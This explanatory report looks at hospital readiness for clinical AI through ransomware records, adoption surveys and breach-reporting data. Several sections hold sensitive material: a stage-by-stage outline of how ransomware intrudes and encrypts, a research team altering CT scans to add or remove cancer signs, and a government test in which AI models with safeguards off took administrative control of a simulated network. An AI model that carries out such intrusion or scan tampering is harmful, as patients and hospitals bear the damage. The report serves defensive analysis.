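# Hospital Security and Readiness for Clinical AI, Judged by the Record of Ransomware Attacks

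## Hospital computer systems, ransomware and clinical AI

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays a ransom, often after the attackers have also stolen data. Criminals have used it against hospitals for about ten years. Over the same period, hospitals have installed more and more software that uses machine learning, which works from patterns in past examples and not only from rules that a programmer wrote. Clinical AI is the part of this software that informs a patient's care, by reading scans, scoring the risk that someone will get worse, or drafting a doctor's notes. Operational AI uses the same techniques to run the hospital, by planning beds and staffing, booking appointments, and preparing bills.

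Hospital computer systems and clinical AI both depend on the networks that ransomware shuts down. A hospital that couldn't keep its ordinary computers running may well be wrong to add AI to them. But this concern combines several separate claims about attacks, patients and AI, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### The path of one scan

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache, and a doctor orders a CT scan of the head. The order starts in the electronic health record, the hospital's main system for patients' histories, orders, results and medication. Practically every US hospital has one. *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, from the US health department's office for health technology (ONC), calls adoption "ubiquitous". The record may run on the hospital's own servers or in a supplier's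 data centre.

The scanner is a connected medical device, meaning a clinical machine attached to the hospital network. Its built-in computer may already run AI. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes models that adjust the scan during image capture. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 86 AI devices that the US regulator authorised in the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 23 had AI built into equipment such as imaging systems and sensors, and 63 were stand-alone software.

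The scanner sends its images to the image archive, which hospital staff usually call PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The archive stores scans and sends them to the people and programs that read them, and it often runs on servers in the hospital. The images travel in a standard format called DICOM, which includes the patient's details and a description of the scan along with the pictures.

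The scan then goes to the AI reader. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a working installation in which the archive forwards each scan to a cloud server, a machine in an outside data centre, as soon as the technologist finishes it. The server selects the algorithms, if any, that suit each series of images and runs them. Marked-up images go back to the archive, where the radiologist checks them. The findings go through a message router to the reporting software, where a dictation command inserts them into the radiologist's report. The finished report goes to the health record, where the emergency doctor reads it.

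A hospital can also run imaging AI entirely on its own systems. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which the scans and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) never leave the hospital. The system writes results directly to the image archive and can pass them to the health record. It also has a silent mode, in which the model runs on real patients' scans before any clinician sees its output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, presents local and cloud installation as two ordinary options for a buyer.

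Neither a cloud AI reader nor an on-site one is clearly more secure. The cloud reader stops working if the archive, the internet link or the supplier's service fails. An on-site reader avoids the last two problems, but it shares a network with the hospital's other systems, so an intruder on that network can reach it. In both designs the AI has permission to write to the archive or the report, so anyone who takes over the AI server can write there too.

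A scan can also reach the wrong algorithm without an attack, because the labels inside DICOM files, the radiology societies warn, vary a great deal and are sometimes incomplete. A hospital looking for signs of tampering has to distinguish them from ordinary inconsistent or missing labels.

### How a ransomware attack unfolds

Attackers first need a way into the hospital's network. They may get in when an employee opens a malicious attachment or types a password into a fake login page. They may also buy a stolen password from another criminal, come in through a supplier's connection, or use a flaw in a machine that can be reached from the internet. Security teams keep lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers have already used, because those are the ones to fix first.

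The first computer that intruders break into is rarely valuable in itself. They use it to reach others, collecting passwords and looking for an administrator's account that controls many machines at once. They also look for the backups, since a hospital that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. Before locking anything, they usually copy whatever data they can find, so they can threaten to release it even if the hospital has working backups.

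The attackers then use software to encrypt files across the network, scrambling them with a key that only they hold. In a note, they demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency, for the key and for a promise not to publish the stolen data. By this point the hospital has probably begun disconnecting its systems, including healthy ones, to stop the spread. Staff go into downtime, working mostly on paper without their usual computers. Managers may ask for ambulance diversion, which sends ambulances to other hospitals because this one can't safely take more patients.

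Rebuilding is the longest part of recovery. Technicians have to find out how the attackers got in, wipe or replace machines, restore data and reconnect everything in a sensible order, and they have to do most of this even if they have the decryption key. In the attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, an employee opened a malicious attachment in March 2021, and the attackers encrypted the systems eight weeks later, on 14 May. They handed over the key for free within a week, but the health service was still decrypting servers in September.

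Those eight weeks matter for AI in two ways. A more watchful organisation might have caught the intruders in that time. The intruders also had wide access to hospital systems and could have done something other than encrypt them. A ransomware gang has to reveal its attack to get paid, whereas someone who wanted to change a scan or a risk score would need to go unnoticed.

### Confidentiality, availability and integrity

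Security specialists sort the damage into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, when people see data they have no right to see; loss of availability, when a system doesn't work when needed; and loss of integrity, when someone has altered a system's data or outputs. Alabdulkarim (2026), a cybersecurity researcher writing for hospital trustees, applies all three to health records, image archives, medical devices and the AI now going into them.

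Lehigh Valley Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, suffered a loss of confidentiality in 2023. A gang stole clinical photographs of cancer patients, undressed for treatment, and posted some online when the hospital group refused to pay. The Irish attack was mainly a loss of availability because hospitals across the country lost the use of their computers at once, though the gang also took data.

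The best-known hospital example of an attack on integrity comes from researchers rather than criminals. In 2019 a team from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, with a hospital's permission, planted a small device in its radiology department and intercepted CT scans on the hospital's network. The team also built software that could add signs of lung cancer to a scan or remove them. The test exposed a weakness in a real hospital, but no patient's diagnosis was at stake, so it is weaker evidence of what attackers do than the other two examples.

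### How much AI hospitals use

The best official figures are for the United States and are two years old. In a 2025 brief, ONC reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their health record in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Predictive AI here means software that sorts or scores people, for example by a patient's chance of deteriorating or missing an appointment. The figures come from an American Hospital Association survey, which about half of hospitals answered, and are weighted to correct for nonresponse.

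| Use of predictive AI, among hospitals that had any | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the course or risks of inpatients | 92% | 92% |
| Finding high-risk outpatients | 78% | 87% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% |
| Billing | 36% | 61% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% |

Operational uses grew fastest, but clinical uses were still more common. Adoption varied widely between hospitals. Predictive AI was in use at 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system, compared with 37% of independent ones. The rate was 96% for large hospitals and 50% for critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote. The hospitals likely to have the smallest security teams therefore have less AI to protect so far.

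The ONC brief also found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their health record system, so much of hospital AI probably goes down whenever the record system does. Of these hospitals, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 79% monitored models after installing them, but only 41% named IT staff among those responsible for the checking. The survey covered accuracy and fairness, but not whether anyone would notice if a model had been altered.

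Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was less common in 2024. In the same survey, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health record and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to an analysis reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

Three more recent sources show AI use rising, but none replaces the 2024 survey because they measure different things. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, mostly for documentation and summaries. That was double the share in 2023, but many of these physicians don't work in hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a market research firm's poll of executives at 120 health systems,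 with 75% using at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The sample is small, and the result is hard to reconcile with ONC's higher rate for system hospitals two years earlier unless the two surveys defined AI differently. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts Census Bureau figures showing that 27.6% of all health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, but hospitals are a small minority of those businesses.

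The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. No device on the list uses generative AI.

That last fact looks odd beside the survey figures because of how US law defines a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the definition excludes software meant for hospital administration or for keeping patient records. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis of the advice. A billing model needs no authorisation, and a program that only drafts notes generally doesn't either.

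The list leaves out much of the AI that hospitals use. It also counts products rather than installations, so one entry might be running in five hundred hospitals or in none. The ONC survey has the opposite gap because it asked about models that work through the health record and would miss a stand-alone scan reader. Nobody publishes a figure for the share of hospitals that use any kind of clinical AI.

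### What readiness means

Readiness here means a hospital's ability to keep attackers away from a given AI tool, to notice if the tool or its data has been altered, and to treat patients safely without it. Readiness can differ from tool to tool, so a hospital might be ready to host a scheduling model but not a program that sets the order in which a radiologist sees head scans.

For the patient with the headache, keeping attackers out means protecting the scanner, the archive, the AI server and the links between them, some of which belong to other companies. Noticing alteration means that someone would find out if the AI began to miss brain bleeds because an intruder had changed the model, or because of data poisoning, which is tampering with the material a model learns from or looks things up in. Alabdulkarim points out that monitoring for this often needs the supplier's help, because the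 hospital can't see inside the model. Carrying on without the tool means that a radiologist still reads the scan in time when the AI is unavailable, and perhaps the archive and the health record too.

A hospital can have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, good paper procedures will get patients through an outage, but they won't reveal when an AI reader is making unnoticed errors. Neither vigilance nor paper forms can undo the theft of data, so confidentiality depends entirely on keeping attackers out.

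### The argument from past attacks

Set out in full, the inference from the record of ransomware to the state of hospitals today has seven premises:

1. Attacks that stop care are frequent enough that a hospital should plan for one.
2. Past attacks are a guide to future ones.
3. Outages harm patients.
4. The networks and devices that AI runs on have weaknesses that attackers use.
5. AI adds to what fails in an outage.
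6. Attackers can make AI give wrong answers with no outage at all.
7. The safeguards that hospitals need are known but often missing.

Therefore many hospitals are not ready to host clinical AI.

The first three premises don't mention AI. If they are true, they also apply to hospitals that have never bought any, and they support better security and paper procedures everywhere. The claim about weak networks and devices is nearly as general. Even casual evidence gives it some support. MedTech Dive reported a security company's 2026 survey of 551 health professionals, in which 44% said their organisations used devices with known, unpatched flaws.

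AI enters the argument through the fifth and sixth premises, and a sceptic can question both. The fifth is that AI adds to what fails in an outage. If a radiologist read every head scan before the tool arrived and still reads every one, losing the tool slows the work and may do no other harm. The premise gets stronger as a hospital reorganises work around the tool, for instance by letting it sort the night's scans and cutting staff to match. Adoption figures don't show how far hospitals have done this. The sixth premise concerns wrong answers without an outage. The ransomware record offers little evidence on this, because extortion depends on the victim noticing the attack, so the evidence has to come largely from experiments.

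The argument therefore doesn't need both the premise about outages and the premise about tampering. Someone who thinks outages do little lasting harm could still conclude that hospitals aren't ready because they would never spot a corrupted model, and someone who finds tampering far-fetched could reach the same conclusion from outages alone. Both would still need the premise about missing safeguards. A hospital with old scanners and frequent attacks may be ready if it has isolated the scanners, tested its backups and drilled its staff. Attack counts don't show whether a hospital has taken these steps, so judging readiness requires evidence about the defences themselves, hospital by hospital if possible.

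The conclusion is also fairly modest. It applies to many hospitals, not all, and calling a hospital "not ready" is weaker than saying it should not install clinical AI. A tool that finds strokes sooner might be worth running on a network with known faults, even though a billing model would not be.

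## What the records of hospital attacks count

The argument starts from the claim that attacks stop hospital care often enough for a hospital to plan for one. The US health department doesn't count such attacks, so the evidence has to come from three other records: the department's public list of data breaches, a university database called THREAT, and a tally by the Health Management Academy, a membership organisation for health system executives. Their totals can differ widely, and for 2025 the federal list has 776 breaches while the Academy's tally has 12 attacks.

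### What puts an attack on each list

The federal list is the *Breach Portal* of the Office for Civil Rights, the part of the health department (HHS) that enforces the rules on the privacy of patient data. The office defines a breach as almost any access to, use of or disclosure of health information that breaks those rules and compromises the information's security or privacy. Hospitals, dentists, insurers and the companies that handle data for them all report breaches, and the public list shows those affecting 500 or more people. A breach does not have to involve a criminal. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Health Care Data Breaches* (2025) gives the example of the insurer Kaiser, which reported 13.4 million records in 2024 because tracking codes on its web pages had passed patients' details to companies such as Google and Microsoft.

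THREAT, short for Tracking Healthcare Ransomware Events and Traits, is narrower. To build it, Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, started with breaches that HackNotice, a security company, had collected from news sites, official databases and the forums where criminals advertise stolen data. They picked out the US care providers, then searched press releases, letters to patients and local news for signs of ransomware. They left out events that these sources called only a "cyberattack". They ended up with 374 attacks from 2016 to 2021. More than half affected clinics, and 82 affected hospitals. An attack didn't have to disrupt care to be included, and the team found evidence of disruption in only 166 of the 374.

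*Hacked to Pieces?*, a later paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, uses the same database but counts 74 attacks that hit 163 hospitals. This set is slightly smaller, probably because it leaves out some specialist hospitals.

The Academy's list is the only one of the three that counts only attacks that disrupted patient care. Van Alstin describes the method in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, an article for the trade site Health Exec. The Academy reviewed news coverage and hospitals' statements from January 2022 to September 2026 and included attacks on hospitals or health systems that had publicly reported effects on patients. It counted each attack once, however many hospitals it hit, and excluded attacks on suppliers. Of the 65 attacks, 58 forced staff to work on paper, 28 postponed surgery, treatment or appointments, and 26 diverted ambulances.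 Many did more than one of these.

### Disruptions missing from the federal portal

If a gang locks a hospital's servers but copies no data, the hospital may have no breach to report, even if it turns ambulances away for a week. Neprash and colleagues explain that federal guidance lets an organisation skip the report if it can show a low probability that anyone's health information was exposed. Attacks that expose fewer than 500 people's data don't appear on the public list either. Some hospitals may also be unsure whether encrypting data without removing it counts as a breach.

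Of the 374 attacks in THREAT, 84 (22.5%) were not on the portal. Organisations reported another 203 more than 60 days after the attack, although the law requires a report within 60 days of discovering a breach. The researchers found no penalty for late reporting. The Academy similarly checked more recent attacks and, according to Van Alstin, found as many as one in five missing, even after allowing a year for reports to arrive. The missing attacks included some of the 65 that the Academy had counted as disrupting care.

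Two groups working on different years got about the same fraction, which is reassuring. But each could only find a missing attack if it had become public somewhere else, so an attack that a hospital neither reported nor admitted is in none of the three records. McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, think this is unlikely for hospitals, since an attack would have to escape the notice of both the health department and every news outlet. That is persuasive for an attack that diverts ambulances across a city, but less so for one that makes two wards use paper records for an afternoon. The Academy itself says the true figure must be higher than the one it gives.

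Even when the portal lists an attack, it doesn't show whether care stopped, because the form has no question about it. Neprash and colleagues suggest requiring hospitals to report diversions and downtime. Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, want a compulsory field for ransomware. The portal has no such field, so they had to identify ransomware cases from written descriptions and web searches.

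Two similar attacks from October 2026 might be recorded differently. The University of New Mexico's health system cancelled clinic appointments and diverted ambulances from the state's only top-level trauma centre, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026). Someone claimed to have stolen patient and employee data, and if that is true, the attack will probably appear on the portal. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reports that staff at a small hospital in Falls City switched to paper and sent critical patients elsewhere while replacing computers and the network. Whether that attack appears on the portal will depend on what happened to the data. Both attacks came after the Academy's cut-off but seem to meet its test, and counting them would bring its 2026 total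 to at least ten.

### Why breach reports rose and disruptions did not

The table compares the records. The portal figures up to 2023 and all the ransomware figures come from Jiang and colleagues. The 2024 total comes from Security Magazine, and the 2025 total and the last column come from Van Alstin's account of the Academy's work. A dash means the record doesn't cover the year or has no comparable figure.

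| Year | Breaches on portal | Ransomware breaches on portal | Attacks in THREAT | Care-disrupting attacks (Academy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 328 | 30 | 43 | – |
| 2021 | 715 | 222 | 91 | – |
| 2022 | 720 | 204 | – | 11 |
| 2023 | 745 | 165 | – | 21 |
| 2024 | 742 | 61 (to October) | – | 13 |
| 2025 | 776 | – | – | 12 |
| 2026 (to September) | – | – | – | 8 |

Breach reports more than doubled between 2016 and 2021 but have risen only about 9% since. The Maryland commission calls the years from 2021 to 2024 "relatively flat". Van Alstin repeats the Academy's statement that 2025 brought the third annual increase in a row, which is hard to reconcile with other counts from the same portal. In the Maryland commission's copy, downloaded in March 2025, the count fell from 747 breaches in 2023 to 731 in 2024.

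Breach counts for 2025 differ because the portal keeps adding late reports. Becker's *Healthcare data breaches over 14 years* listed 546, using data published in the last week of that year. Early in 2026, Security Magazine reported a 4.3% fall from 2024. By June, The HIPAA Journal had counted 772 and was calling 2025 the worst year ever, so the reported fall was actually a rise. Late reports are normal, but there were more than usual because the portal gained no entries during a 43-day government shutdown, as Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* notes.

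The portal lists breaches by the year they were reported, which may not be the year they occurred. In its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, the office that runs the portal counts 663 large breaches that occurred in 2024, compared with the 742 the portal lists under that year.

A bigger problem is that one attack can produce many reports. In May 2023 a criminal group exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and took data from thousands of organisations. The Maryland commission found that at least 6 of the 16 breaches reported in the state that year came from MOVEit. Johns Hopkins, the government contractor Maximus and several of Maximus's clients each filed a report. Across all industries, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) traced 8,019 breach filings with state and federal agencies to 4,080 separate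 events.

The yearly figures in Jiang and colleagues add up to 622 ransomware breaches on the portal from 2016 to 2021, but only 290 of the attacks in THREAT are on the portal. Duplicate reports may also explain part of this gap. The rest probably comes mostly from insurers and suppliers, which THREAT leaves out.

Breaches can rise while disruptions don't, because stealing files through a transfer program is a serious breach of privacy but leaves the hospital's scanners and records working. The portal also includes breaches at suppliers, which the Academy excludes. Criminals may have moved towards theft without encryption, which would fit the fall in ransomware breaches from 222 in 2021 to 165 in 2023. But these figures don't support a firm conclusion, because investigations of most of the recent cases were still open and the researchers had to classify them from what they could find on the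 web.

The Academy's own series is too short and uneven to show a trend, so the drop after its 2023 peak of 21 is not good evidence of progress. If attacks came at random at a steady average of about 14 a year, totals at least this uneven would occur roughly one time in four. The result could also change if a few local papers covered a few more attacks.

The Academy's series can't be joined to THREAT's either. McGlave and colleagues report that nearly 75% of hospital ransomware attacks affected care, which for 74 attacks over six years means about nine a year. The Academy's average is about 14. Some of that difference may be real growth, but the Academy accepts any cyberattack, while THREAT requires evidence of ransomware. The records support a rise in ransomware attacks on care providers up to 2021, but they don't establish whether attacks that stop hospital care have risen or fallen since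 2022.

Other published figures are much larger. The American Hospital Association cites an FBI figure of 460 ransomware attacks on the health sector in 2025, but that sector includes far more than hospitals. The HIPAA Journal's *72% of Healthcare Orgs Report Disruption to Patient Care Due to Cyberattacks* describes a survey in which 93% of organisations had suffered an attack within a year, and 72% of those said that it disrupted care. Taken literally, these figures mean that attacks disrupt care at two-thirds of health organisations every year. Respondents presumably counted brief and minor problems that newspapers would not cover, so the survey is weak evidence of how often a hospital loses its main systems.

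### Counts in Europe and Britain

European rules come closer to counting disruption. EU network security law requires essential health providers to report incidents that significantly disrupt their services, whether or not anyone took data. The European Commission reported 309 significant incidents in health care for 2023, more than in any other critical sector. However, national reporting thresholds differ, and the total includes incidents outside hospitals.

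ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used public reports to count 215 incidents in the health sector of the EU and neighbouring countries from January 2021 to March 2023. Hospitals were involved in 42% of them. That is about 40 hospital incidents a year, nearly three times the Academy's average, but ENISA included incidents that didn't interrupt care. The two figures can't show whether European hospitals are safer than American ones.

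In Britain, the data protection regulator publishes breach reports by sector. British law treats losing access to personal data as a breach, so a locked record system can count even if nobody copied anything. Some individual attacks also have a more useful measure, the amount of care disrupted. After criminals attacked a London pathology supplier in 2024, NHS England counted the postponed appointments and operations, including more than 10,000 appointments. None of the three American records includes a count of patients whose care was disrupted.

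### The chance of an attack on one hospital

Calculating risk from a count of attacks requires knowing how many hospitals could have been attacked. McGlave and colleagues matched THREAT to 4,531 general acute-care hospitals and found that 163 had suffered a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021. The paper reports this as 3.7%, but 163 out of 4,531 is 3.6%. Over the six years, that averages about 27 hospitals a year, or 0.6%.

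This average probably understates the risk at the end of the period. THREAT lists 13 attacks affecting hospitals in 2016 and 23 in 2021. If the number of hospitals hit per attack stayed the same, the rate for 2021 would be about 1%. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.6% gives a hospital a 6% chance of at least one attack, and a risk of 1% gives it a nearly 10% chance. These figures are averages across hospitals whose risks differ considerably, and they cover only successful ransomware attacks.

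The calculation also depends on what one counts. In May 2024, ransomware took health records offline at about 140 hospitals belonging to Ascension, a national chain. In the Academy's list, this is one of 13 attacks that year. Leaving it out would lower the year's total by 8% and the total since 2022 by less than 2%.

Counting hospitals instead of attacks gives a very different result. THREAT's 74 attacks hit an average of 2.2 hospitals each. If the other 12 attacks of 2024 matched that average, they hit about 26 hospitals, or 0.6% of the 4,531. Adding Ascension's 140 brings the total to 166, or 3.7%. That single attack raises the share of hospitals hit in 2024 about sixfold, and it affected nearly as many hospitals as THREAT recorded in six years.

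The higher figure is the right measure of how many hospitals lost their systems in 2024. It would be a bad forecast for an independent hospital in 2025, which an attacker can't reach through a parent company. A hospital in a large chain has to consider the chance of an attack on the whole chain, which is hard to estimate from the experience of small hospitals. Large attacks also reduce the number of independent cases in the data, since the 163 hospitals in THREAT were affected by only 74 attacks.

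Whether hospitals should plan for a risk of around 1% a year depends on how long the disruption lasts. Neprash and colleagues knew the length of the disruption for 99 attacks on all kinds of care provider, and the average was about 16 days. At an annual risk of 0.6%, that is an average of a little over two hours of disruption per hospital per year. The disruption falls on a few hospitals and can last weeks, whereas two hours a year at every hospital would hardly matter. About a third of the disruptions of known length lasted more than two weeks. Hospitals therefore have good reason to plan for an attack, even though most can expect to get through any given decade without one.

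## What past attacks can and cannot predict

An average risk of about 1% a year doesn't show which hospitals are in most danger, or whether the danger is the same now as when the recorded attacks happened. The argument's second premise, that past attacks are a guide to future ones, depends on both.

### Which hospitals suffered attacks

McGlave and colleagues compared the 163 general hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021 with the 4,368 that were not. They used every hospital's 2019 characteristics, whatever the year of its attack, so that changes affecting all hospitals wouldn't look like differences between the two groups.

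| Characteristic | Attacked hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Average net operating revenue | $361 million | $222 million |
| Made a profit | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| Major trauma centre (level 1 or 2) | 23.9% | 12.9% |
| Emergency room | 80.4% | 73.2% |
| Obstetric unit | 68.7% | 47.1% |
| Critical access hospital | 6.1% | 30.5% |
| Rural location | 26.4% | 48.9% |
| Comprehensive electronic health record | 72.9% | 74.4% |
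| "Most Wired" designation | 31.3% | 33.2% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last two, which concern computer systems. By the same figures, about 6.5% of the major trauma centres were attacked in the six years, compared with 0.7% of critical access hospitals, which are small and rural.

The researchers suggest that criminals may choose hospitals that can afford a large ransom or whose patients can't wait for care. That is plausible, but the paper compares one characteristic at a time, and big city hospitals tend to have money as well as a trauma centre and an obstetric unit. They also have more staff who might open a malicious attachment, so even criminals who sent emails at random would hit them more often. The researchers couldn't see failed attacks, and they acknowledge they can't separate weak defences from deliberate targeting. The 163 cases also came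 from only 74 attacks.

On the two measures available, the victims' systems were no less advanced than other hospitals'. This suggests that attackers didn't mostly get into hospitals with neglected computers, but neither measure is really about security. The first records whether a hospital keeps its notes, medication lists, test results and similar information electronically. The second is a designation from an association of health IT executives, which calls it a "digital health check-up". A hospital could do well on both and still have no usable backups. A more digital hospital also has more for an attacker to lock, which might cancel out the benefit of a better IT department.

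Timing is another problem, because a hospital attacked in 2017 could have replaced its systems by 2019 and would then look more advanced in the data than it was when the attackers got in. The researchers also had health record data for only 96 of the attacked hospitals, so the attacked group could plausibly have been anywhere from about 11 percentage points less likely to 8 points more likely than other hospitals to have a comprehensive record. The result is weak evidence against the idea that poor IT makes attacks more likely, and almost no evidence about the effect of poor security.

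The record is more useful for predicting attacks in a region than at a single hospital. The study divided the country into 306 hospital markets, and 72 of them (23.5%) contained at least one hospital attacked during those six years. A typical hospital was therefore much more likely to have an attack somewhere in its market than to be attacked itself.

### What one hospital's history reveals

Years without an attack do not prove that a hospital's defences work, as a calculation with invented rates shows.

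Suppose half of all hospitals have weak defences, and attackers hit 1.2% of these each year and 0.6% of the rest. The average, 0.9%, is close to the real risk estimated from the attack records. With no other information about a hospital, the chance that it has weak defences is 50%.

The hospital then goes six years without an attack. The chance of this is 93.0% for a weak hospital (0.988 to the sixth power) and 96.5% for a strong one. Because the two kinds are equally common, the chance that this hospital is weak is now 93.0 divided by the sum of 93.0 and 96.5, which is 49%, down from 50%. At these rates, it would take about 67 years without an attack to bring that chance down to 40%.

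An attack is much more informative than the absence of one. A weak hospital has a 6.99% chance of at least one attack in six years, and a strong one has a 3.55% chance. The same calculation puts the chance that an attacked hospital is weak at about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that its defences were strong.

The result changes little if weak hospitals face ten times the risk rather than double, with the average still at 0.9%. Six clean years would then lower the chance that a hospital is weak only to 48%, while an attack would raise it to about 91%. A clean record is weak evidence because attacks are so rare that most hospitals will avoid one for years, whatever the state of their defences.

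Real hospitals are harder to judge than the imaginary ones because they also differ in how much they attract attackers. Trauma centres suffered attacks at nearly nine times the rate of critical access hospitals, a far bigger difference than the twofold one assumed for weak defences. A critical access hospital may have a clean record just because it is small and remote. An attack on a hospital in a chain may have come through the parent company's network, in which case we can learn very little from it about the hospital's own staff or equipment.

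### How a breach changes a hospital

An attack also becomes less informative with time, because hospitals change their systems afterwards. Five years after a breach, a hospital may have replaced the passwords, servers and habits involved. Those changes can affect patients too. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) matched the federal breach list to Medicare's figures on the quality of care at 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change at hospitals that had reported a breach with the change over the same period at hospitals that had not.

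Heart attack care got worse at hospitals after a data breach. A patient who arrives with chest pain should have an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes. Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) reports that the average wait for one rose by as much as 2.7 minutes at breached hospitals. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by as many as 36 per 10,000 patients. The HIPAA Journal quotes the researchers as saying that the death rate had been falling by about 0.4 percentage points a year, so a rise of 0.23 to 0.36 points cancelled most of a year's progress.

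The researchers attribute the rise in delays and deaths to added security that slowed care. After a breach, federal investigators may oversee corrections such as longer passwords, extra login checks and computers that log out sooner when idle. Each of these can delay a nurse or doctor by some seconds at a critical moment. As evidence, Johnson noted that delays and deaths kept rising for about three years, long after the breach, before tapering off.

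The kinds of breach partly support this explanation. *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), an earlier working paper, counted 264 breaches from 2011 to 2015, of which only 23 were hacking or IT incidents. Most of the others involved lost or stolen property, or people seeing or sharing records without permission. A missing laptop doesn't stop a hospital from recording electrocardiograms, so if breaches did slow care, the hospital's response is a more likely cause than the breach itself.

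For the same reason, the study isn't about ransomware, although the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2019) put ransomware first in its headline about the findings. Choi and Johnson suggest that ransomware could do more harm than the breaches they studied, but they can't test that with their data.

Several of the site's readers objected that a badly run hospital might have both poor security and poor care. The method compares each hospital with its own past, so a hospital that was equally bad throughout wouldn't produce the result, but one that was getting worse might. In the working paper, death rates at hospitals that later had breaches had followed about the same course before the breaches as death rates at other hospitals. Adding patient safety measures, where hospitals had reported them, didn't change the results, though Choi and Johnson concede that these measures may not capture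 the quality of care very well.

The argument from timing is weaker than it looks because Medicare's death rate for each year is an average over the previous 36 months, as the working paper explains. A few bad months would therefore keep the published rate high for about three years, even if care had returned to normal much sooner. Choi and Johnson thought the real effect probably lasted less than three years. The averaging affects the figures for deaths, but not necessarily those for slower electrocardiograms.

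The biggest gap is that the researchers didn't observe the security measures, so they didn't know which hospitals had lengthened their passwords or shortened their logout times. Johnson said they couldn't determine exactly what caused the change. In the working paper, the rise in deaths didn't differ significantly between large and small breaches, or between those caused by outsiders and insiders. One would expect this if hospitals responded to every breach with the same new rules, but also if a breach were only a sign of some other trouble. The link between breaches and worse heart attack care is fairly well supported, but the explanation for it is reasonable and untested.

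Even so, the possibility matters for hospitals that want to strengthen their defences before adding AI. Johnson recommends testing new security steps with the people who will use them and building in an emergency override. Some useful measures, such as better backups, add no work for doctors at the bedside.

### AI systems that break into networks unaided

All the attacks in the record up to 2021 needed skilled people to work their way through a network, and the number of such people is limited. If AI can do that work, the rate of past attacks could be a poor guide to the rate over the next few years.

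The strongest evidence that it can comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test of OpenAI models on a simulated company network. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the network's research systems and gave them no further guidance. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route for the model to find, and its design followed many recommended security practices.

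*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

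The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other advantages. Automatic protection software was running, but there was no human or AI security team to respond to an intrusion. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones.

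Other conditions made the test network harder to attack than a hospital. The simulated network was small and had none of the old equipment that builds up in a real organisation. Its software updates dated from before September 2026, so they were more than two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but many hospital machines are further behind. The absence of defenders is also less artificial than it sounds, because the attackers in Ireland had eight weeks inside the network, while the median run in AISI's test lasted less than a day.

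AISI's test shows that a model can now get administrative control of some research systems without a skilled person directing each step. Ransomware gangs look for that kind of control before they encrypt anything. But AISI didn't test a hospital, and control of some research systems is not a hospital shutdown. The test also doesn't show how often a model would succeed against people who were watching for it.

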